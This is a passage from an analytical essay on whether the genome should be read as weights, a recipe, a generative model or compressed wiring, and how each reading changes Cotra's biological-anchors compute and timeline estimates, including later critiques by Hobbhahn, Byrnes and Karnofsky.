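A training script needs a computer to run it, and the 100 lines in Lillicrap and Kording's example call software libraries that are far longer. Mitchell and Cheney (2024), in *The Genomic Code*, describe the equivalent machinery in an embryo. The DNA of a fertilized egg comes wrapped in proteins that leave some sites accessible and cover others, and the egg also contains the proteins that first read the DNA. When the cell divides, the new cells can end up with different proteins, which read different parts of the genome and produce still other proteins. The embryo therefore builds new machinery for reading the genome as it develops, whereas a computer stays the same while it runs a script. Much of development also follows from physics, so the genome doesn't have to describe how proteins fold or how membranes stretch.

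Some people conclude that the size of the genome is a poor measure of how much an animal inherits. A lizard's DNA in a human egg would presumably not produce a lizard, so part of the specification must be in the egg. The usual reply is that the same kind of egg and womb can produce every variety of human being, so the information must be in the DNA. That argument works for the differences between people, but what all people share could still come from outside the DNA.

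A better reply is that the genome specifies most of its own machinery. Mitchell and Cheney note that the mother's genome directs the production of the proteins in the egg and the chemical marks on its DNA. This resembles a compiler written in its own language, whose source code describes it fully but can't be used without a working copy to start from. The egg supplies the working copy, and the extra information in it could be small, though nobody has measured it. The womb supplies warmth, nutrients and hormones, and it is hard to see how these could specify which groups of neurons should connect. If a description can assume a human cell, 750 megabytes therefore seems a sound upper limit on inherited wiring rules, but that limit doesn't apply to a description that has to start from chemistry alone.

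### Inborn skills and scattered settings

Byrnes's mapping is weakest for Karpathy's zebra, which starts with circuits that already work, whereas an ordinary training run starts from random weights. A recipe can include better starting weights, and the small genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues generate them from a few thousand numbers. But then the genome contains starting weights as well as settings and learning rules, and we can't tell from its total length how much of it goes to each. Byrnes allows for this in his concession about instincts, and so does Marblestone, who places the prewired part mostly outside the cortex.

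The genome also isn't organized like code. In a training script, a programmer can change the learning rate on one line without touching the cost function. Mitchell and Cheney stress that most traits depend on many genetic variants with tiny effects, and that most variants affect several traits. Probably no single place in the genome sets how fast the cortex learns. Animals also tolerate many mutations, whereas random edits to a script often stop it from running.

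For this reason Mitchell and Cheney reject several familiar metaphors. The parts of a blueprint correspond to parts of the building, and a blueprint doesn't explain how to build it. A program suggests explicit instructions in a fixed order. They find a baking recipe closer, because the baker only sets up the conditions for chemical reactions that produce a slightly different cake each time. They object that this metaphor offers no mechanism, but a training recipe is more specific because it includes a learning rule that experiments can test, as the maze experiments do.

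### The genome as a generative model

Mitchell and Cheney propose instead that the genome encodes a generative model of the organism. Their example is the variational autoencoder, a network that can learn to draw new pictures of horses. Its first half, the encoder, compresses each training picture into a few numbers, called latent variables. Its second half, the decoder, produces a copy of the picture from them. Training reduces the difference between the picture and its copy, which forces the latent variables to capture what horses have in common. The encoder gives a range for each latent variable rather than an exact value, and the decoder draws from these ranges at random, so it can produce horses that were not in the training pictures.

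In the analogy, evolution is the encoder, the genome is the narrow layer and development is the decoder. Mitchell and Cheney also picture the genes as a network. Genes that regulate one another are connected, the strength of each connection depends on how tightly certain molecules bind, and natural selection adjusts these strengths over many generations. On this account the genome is structured somewhat like a set of weights, even if it functions as a recipe. This gives some support to the idea behind the genome anchor, that evolution trained the genome.

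The analogy explains some facts that are hard to explain if the genome is a program. Breeders can increase one trait without changing the average of others, although the genes involved affect many traits. Some image models can similarly change a face's age without changing its expression, because combinations of latent variables control these features separately. One ant genome can produce workers, soldiers or queens, depending on conditions, much as one model can have several stable outcomes.

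But the comparison with a variational autoencoder is inexact. In the autoencoder, randomness enters through the latent variables, whereas in an embryo it comes from the decoding. The autoencoder compares its output with a target picture, but natural selection has no target animal for comparison and acts only through reproductive success. The largest mismatch is in where the information is stored. An autoencoder's decoder may have millions of weights, while the code for one picture of a horse is a short list of numbers, so most of what the model has learned about horses is in the decoder. If the genome were only the short list, most of the information about how to build a human would have to be in the cell, although the genome encodes the cell's own proteins. Mitchell and Cheney suggest that the genome and the egg could together count as the generative model, which avoids this problem but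 makes the comparison less precise.

They say that organisms are not literally autoencoders, and they offer the idea as a framework for others to formalize, without simulating it themselves. The framework deals with how a body takes shape and says almost nothing about learning from experience. It could describe how the genome builds a newborn brain and its learning rules, after which experience would train that brain as in Byrnes's mapping.

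## How does each reading change a forecast built on parameter counts?

Cotra's forecast uses a parameter count to estimate an amount of computation, and uses that to estimate a date. If the genome corresponds to weights, it supplies the parameter count. If it corresponds to a recipe or to compressed wiring, the estimate needs other inputs. Depending on the reading, the computation estimate can range from 10²⁴ to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

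### The formula term by term

The genome anchor uses the same formula as Cotra's three neural network hypotheses:

$$\text{training FLOP} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ counts operations per subjective second, so it doesn't depend on how fast the model runs. As Epoch AI explains, if a language model runs on hardware a thousand times as fast as a brain and reads a thousand times faster than a person, it has the same $F$ as a brain. Cotra's value of 10¹⁶ is ten times her figure for the brain, to allow for the state of neural network design in 2020.

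$H$ is the effective horizon length in subjective seconds. For a true-or-false question about a sentence, it is roughly the length of the sentence. It can be much shorter than the task. A game of Dota 2 takes about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's Dota program learned to play well with a horizon of about two minutes, because its excellent fast combat made up for mediocre strategy. If a model needs $N$ data points of one second and $M$ data points of 10,000 seconds, the effective horizon is the average,

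$$H = \frac{N \times 1 + M \times 10^4}{N + M}.$$

With a million short data points and ten long ones, the effective horizon $H$ is 1.1 seconds. Cotra calls $H$ her biggest source of uncertainty. In one of her models, a fraction $q$ of the data trains the shortest skills, the same fraction of the remainder trains slightly longer ones, and so on up to about 32 years. With $q = 0.8$, $H$ is 15 minutes, and with $q = 0.2$ it is 4.4 years.

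Cotra estimates the number of data points as $KP^{\alpha}$, where $P$ is the parameter count and $K$ and $\alpha$ come from measurements on existing networks. If $\alpha$ is 0.8, doubling the parameters requires about 74% more data points. The genome can affect this estimate only through $P$.

### The genome as weights

Under the genome anchor, $P$ is 7.5 × 10⁸ and the horizon averages about five subjective years, or 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds. With one data point per parameter, this gives

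$$10^{16} \times 1.6 \times 10^{8} \times 7.5 \times 10^{8} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{33} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Cotra's median is about 3 × 10³³, which implies 2.5 data points per parameter at these central values. Her worked example with $K$ = 1,700 and $\alpha$ = 0.8 would require 28 per parameter and give 3 × 10³⁴. She used ranges for both numbers, so the difference isn't a mistake, but it shows that the anchor is uncertain by at least a factor of ten even if the genome sets the parameter count exactly.

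The neural network hypotheses use the same $F$ and centre on 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Cotra's medians for them are 10³¹ FLOP for short horizons, 3 × 10³⁴ for medium and 10³⁸ for long. The genome anchor also assumes long horizons, but its median is about 30,000 times lower than the long-horizon network's because it has far fewer parameters.

In the interpretation that Cotra finds more convincing, the genome only limits the number of long episodes, and the total training computation hardly changes. Suppose a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters trains on one 32-second data point per parameter, plus 7.5 × 10⁸ episodes of five years. The short tasks take about 10³² FLOP and the long episodes 1.2 × 10³³. The average horizon over all the data is about seven minutes, which is within Cotra's short-horizon range of one second to 17 minutes. The genome anchor is then a short-horizon neural network hypothesis,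 and the genome only helps to choose the horizon.

### The genome as a recipe

The length of a recipe doesn't determine how many weights it produces or, as the concept of logical depth shows, how much computation it takes to run. The genome's 750 megabytes therefore don't enter the forecast. On Byrnes's mapping, parameters correspond to synapses, and one training run uses as much computation as a brain performs while growing up. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, that is 10²⁴ FLOP, the figure behind Cotra's lifetime anchor.

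Cotra doubts that engineers could match this and sets the median a thousand times higher, at about 10²⁷. One reason is that artificial networks need far more experience than people do. She equates GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens with about 100 lifetimes of reading, and by the same measure Llama 3's 15.6 trillion come to about 5,000 lifetimes. She also cites AI researcher Paul Christiano's comparison of human technologies with their natural counterparts, in which manufacturing costs were typically 1,000 to 100,000 times worse than nature's. Babies may also be born with a grasp of faces, objects or grammar that researchers would have to build in or train. Her median rises to 10²⁸ after she gives less weight to amounts of computation that companies could already afford in 2020, since nobody had trained a transformative model with them.

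One run is enough only if the recipe is already known. Otherwise someone has to try different recipes, which is the outer loop. Byrnes guessed this would take 10 to 100 runs, "not based on anything in particular", and suggested that a better figure could come from studying how much tuning people do when each run is very expensive. That many runs would raise the compute for one lifetime to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, or between 10²⁸ and 10²⁹ with Cotra's factor of a thousand.

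These figures also depend on learning efficiency. Byrnes gives the model as many parameters as a brain has synapses but only about one lifetime of experience. By Cotra's data rule, a network with 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters needs about 3 × 10¹⁴ data points, which would add up to 300,000 lifetimes even at one second each. The recipe reading therefore gives a low compute estimate only if researchers find a learning method that uses data far more efficiently than today's. Cotra thinks they are unlikely to find one within a few years. She considers the alternative of a much smaller model, running at 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP per subjective second, but it would have to be far more efficient than a brain.

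Some participants in later discussions of the forecast thought the lifetime anchor deserved more weight, because language models had begun to learn new tasks from a few examples. Others replied that bees can do that too. They also argued that if brain-like efficiency were enough for long-term planning, mice or bees could easily have evolved to plan that way, but they didn't. A possible answer is that gradient descent may be a better learning algorithm than anything neurons can run, and that a language model sees much more varied material than any animal. One participant proposed testing whether models that are good at short tasks also become good at much longer ones with little further training, which would support the lifetime anchor. Improvement on short tasks alone would not distinguish the views, because both sides expect it.

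### Searching for the recipe by evolution

Byrnes's estimate of 10 to 100 runs depends on people diagnosing what went wrong and improving the next attempt. Blind search needs many more runs. The maze experiments used about 65 million lives to evolve 1,347 inherited numbers. If a search for a brain's learning rules took as many lives, each requiring 10²⁴ FLOP, the total would be 6.5 × 10³¹ FLOP. This is a loose extrapolation, since a brain's recipe is probably much longer and each life in the maze lasted only 1,600 steps.

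At the far end, researchers would simulate evolution itself. Cotra estimates the computation from three quantities:

- Animals with neurons have existed for about 6 × 10⁸ years, which she rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
- She assumes about 10²¹ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any time.
- She takes the average one to be like a nematode, a tiny worm, with a nervous system that performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second.

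The product is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Nematodes dominate the calculation only because there are so many of them. All seven billion people together perform about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP per second, roughly as much as the nematodes' 10²⁵.

Cotra thinks this is probably more than researchers would need. Natural populations grow as large as their surroundings can support, which is probably much larger than an efficient search requires, and survival is a noisy signal of ability. Critics have pointed out that the estimate leaves out the compute needed to simulate the environment. They estimate that this would take anywhere from 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is negligible, to 10⁴⁵ or more for the whole Earth.

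The genome anchor fits on the same scale, since each of its 7.5 × 10⁸ episodes takes about as much computation as one or two brain lifetimes. Byrnes and Cotra therefore disagree more about how many lifetimes the outer loop needs than about how much computation each one takes. Byrnes guesses tens, while the genome anchor implies nearly a billion.

### The genome as compressed wiring

If the genome is a compressed form of the newborn brain's wiring, a search has to find only the wiring rules. But the brain still uses every synapse those rules produce, so $F$ stays at 10¹⁶ and only the number of data points falls.

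If the search covers all 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes and each test takes five years, the formula again gives 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra's intuition that evolution searched among small genomes fits this reading at least as well as it fits weights. She also notes that a more careful version would ask what fraction of the genome is relevant to the brain. If that fraction is 1%, or 7.5 megabytes, the total falls to about 10³¹ FLOP with one data point per byte. Testing an inborn skill can also be much quicker than testing the ability to learn over years. With a one-day horizon and the whole genome, the total would be about 6 × 10²⁹ FLOP. But that would be enough only for inborn skills, such as a colt's ability to walk, and a transformative model also has to learn.

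Generating the synapses from the rules takes little computation if the rules are selective. A genomic network of about 2,600 parameters, the size calculated earlier for a whole brain, performs about 5,000 operations per connection. For 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, that is at most 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about an hour and a half of computation for a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. But checking every possible pair of 10¹¹ neurons would take 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or fifty lifetimes of brain computation, before any learning.

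The compression experiments provide no evidence that the search could take less compute, since Shuvaev and colleagues had to train the full network in every round. At the scale of a brain, this method would take at least as much compute as training the large network in the usual way, for which Cotra's median estimates range from 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP.

### The readings and today's training runs

The last column of the table compares each figure with the largest Llama 3 model, which took about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Figures "with markup" include Cotra's factor of a thousand.

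| Reading of the genome | What the search has to do | Training FLOP | Compared with Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (genome anchor) | 7.5 × 10⁸ five-year episodes | 10³³; Cotra's median is 3 × 10³³ | 25 to 75 million times more |
| Recipe, already known | Nothing; one lifetime of training | 10²⁴ | 40 times less |
| Same, with markup | | 10²⁷ | 25 times more |
| Recipe, found by people | 10 to 100 lifetimes | 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | From 4 times less to 2.5 times more |
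| Same, with markup | | 10²⁸ to 10²⁹ | 250 to 2,500 times more |
| Recipe, evolved as in the mazes | 65 million lifetimes | 6.5 × 10³¹ | 1.6 million times more |
| Recipe, found by simulating evolution | All animals with neurons | 10⁴¹ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ times more |
| Compressed wiring, direct search | Rules of 7.5 to 750 megabytes, five-year episodes | 10³¹ to 10³³ | 250,000 to 25 million times more |
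| Compressed wiring, copied from trained networks | Train the full network repeatedly | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ or more | At least 250,000 times more |

A training run that uses one lifetime of brain computation is no longer large. According to Epoch AI, training Google's 2022 language model PaLM took 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers rarely publish figures for their newest models, but Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* uses Epoch's data to put growth in the largest runs at 3.6-fold a year. If they have grown at that rate since Llama 3 in 2024, they reached about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP by mid-2026, half of the marked-up lifetime figure.

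None of these runs has produced a transformative model in Cotra's sense, which counts against the idea that 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP is enough with any recipe now in use. For Byrnes, a run that falls short is one more trial of the wrong recipe, so these results don't count against his view. This makes his view hard to test, because he gives a number of runs without saying which past runs count toward it.

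### Who dropped the anchor

Cotra herself assigned the genome anchor only 10%. She gave the lifetime anchor 5%, the short-, medium- and long-horizon networks 20%, 30% and 15%, and evolution 10%. The remaining 10% covered the possibility that a transformative model would need even more computation than evolution. (Epoch AI's summary swaps the weights for short and long horizons.)

Others give the genome anchor even less weight. Marius Hobbhahn's *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022) reruns Cotra's model with the anchor's weight cut to 1%, because he finds the step from bytes in the genome to parameters in a network implausible. One AI safety researcher, who had adopted Cotra's timelines more or less unchanged, ignored the genome anchor completely and found the structure of the neural network hypotheses much more likely to give the right answer.

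These objections, like Byrnes's, are all about the analogy. None of them shows that 3 × 10³³ is wrong, and the neural network hypotheses, which the critics mostly kept, have medians above and below it.

Hobbhahn's version also has a much earlier median date, 2036 instead of 2052, but the genome anchor has little to do with that. He made several other changes at the same time:

| Assumption | Cotra, 2020 | Hobbhahn's best guess |
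|---|---|---|
| Time for algorithms to become twice as efficient | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.3 to 1.6 years |
| $F$ compared with the brain | 10 times more | 3 times less |
| Weight on the genome anchor | 10% | 1% |
| Weight on the evolution anchor | 10% | 3% |
| Weight on the lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% |
| Median date | about 2052 | about 2036 |

Hobbhahn's lower $F$ especially affects the neural network hypotheses, in which a model that performs fewer operations also has fewer parameters and needs less data. Cotra estimates that a tenfold change in $F$ therefore changes their training computation about a hundredfold, so Hobbhahn's thirtyfold reduction lowers it roughly a thousandfold. The genome anchor's training computation falls only thirtyfold, because its parameter count doesn't depend on $F$. In a December 2023 update, Hobbhahn moved his median for artificial general intelligence to 2030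 or earlier.

### What happens to the forecast without the anchor

The effect of dropping the anchor can be bounded without rerunning the model. Let $p$ be the overall probability that a transformative model is affordable by some year and $g$ the probability if the genome anchor is right. Spreading the anchor's 10% over everything else in proportion gives

$$p' = \frac{p - 0.1\,g}{0.9}.$$

Epoch AI reports an overall probability of about 47% by 2050. Since $g$ lies between 0 and 1, the new probability is between 41% and 52%. Both extremes are unrealistic because the genome anchor's median is close to the middle of the whole distribution. If $g$ is 60%, for example, the forecast falls from 47% to 46%.

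The growth Cotra expected in affordable computation also limits the effect on the forecast. For the years after 2025, she assumed that spending would double every two years, the price of computation would halve every two and a half, and algorithms would become twice as efficient every two to three. At those rates, affordable effective computation grows tenfold in less than three years. The genome anchor's median is a tenth of the medium-horizon network's, so even replacing one with the other would move the date by only a few years.

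Moving the 10% to the recipe reading has a larger effect on the near future. Epoch AI gives about an 8% probability of success by 2030, which would rise to at most 18% if the recipe reading made success by then certain. Moving the median substantially requires applying Byrnes's view to the whole forecast. Someone who did this by eye from Cotra's charts, leaving her other assumptions alone, got a 50% chance by about 2035.

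### The larger error

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 on his blog Astral Codex Ten and found that the choice of anchors had mattered little. The anchors that require the least and the most compute roughly cancel out, and keeping only the medium-horizon network anchor barely changes the estimates.

Cotra's main error was in algorithmic progress, the part of the model on which she said she had spent the least time. She relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Hernandez and Brown, who measured how much computation networks needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The requirement fell 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for a transformative model, partly because researchers can't optimize directly for a task nobody has solved yet. Later research showed that the measured speed varies tenfold with the difficulty of the task. Image classification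 was an easy task with little left to gain, whereas progress on leading models was about threefold a year. With growth in spending and hardware included, effective computation grew 10.7-fold a year, compared with the 3.6-fold that the forecast implied.

The table gives a rough estimate of how much this matters for each reading. It starts from the 10²³ FLOP that the review gives for GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes constant growth, which can't continue forever.

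| Requirement with 2020 algorithms | FLOP | Year at 3.6× | Year at 10.7× |
|---|---|---|---|
| One lifetime, with markup | 10²⁷ | 2027 | 2024 |
| 100 lifetimes, with markup | 10²⁹ | 2031 | 2026 |
| Genome anchor | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Medium-horizon network | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

At the faster rate, the gap between the genome anchor and the medium-horizon network shrinks to about a year, while changing the growth rate moves either date by about a decade. The dates in the first two rows have mostly passed. If a recipe that worked with 2020 methods had needed only 100 marked-up lifetimes, somebody could have paid for it by now, though not necessarily have found it. John Crox's 2025 recalculation with Epoch's growth figures is more thorough. Applied to Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, it moves the median from 2043 to 2030.

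The review also questions the multi-year horizons that the genome anchor depends on. Most human projects take less than a year or can be split into parts that do, and AI systems were by then close to completing tasks that take a person a day. But the horizon in Cotra's formula is the amount of experience needed to tell a better model from a worse one, not the length of task a model can complete. A model may learn to do a day's work from feedback that arrives every few minutes. The effective horizon would then be short even for long tasks, and the genome anchor's five years would look too long.

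### Anchors as bounds

In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defends the approach but not its individual numbers, and he agrees with most of the criticisms. The model assumes that someone will build transformative AI by brute-force training on very long tasks. Karnofsky expects that nobody will build it that way, and that computation won't be the only obstacle. A breakthrough inspired by neuroscience could bring it much sooner, and a lack of suitable training environments could delay it for a long time.

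He uses the anchors to judge which probabilities are defensible. The model projects that by 2060 developers could afford training runs about as large as anyone can imagine needing, and that by 2100 they could match all the computation of evolution. The table shows his estimates and the range of other estimates he could sympathize with.

| Transformative AI by | His probability | Range he finds defensible |
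|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two thirds | one third to 90% |

The genome anchor is nearly irrelevant for setting bounds on the forecast. The upper bound comes from the hypotheses that require the most compute, evolution and the long-horizon network, and the lower bound comes from the lifetime anchor. The genome anchor falls between them, so anyone who accepts Karnofsky's argument can drop the comparison between bytes and parameters without changing either bound.

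Faster growth makes the very large runs affordable sooner, which strengthens his claim that it would be surprising if transformative AI arrived after 2060. It also weakens the limit of 50% for 2036, because the computation he expected to be scarce then may be available years earlier. Astral Codex Ten reports that current estimates mostly fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and that Cotra's model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median.
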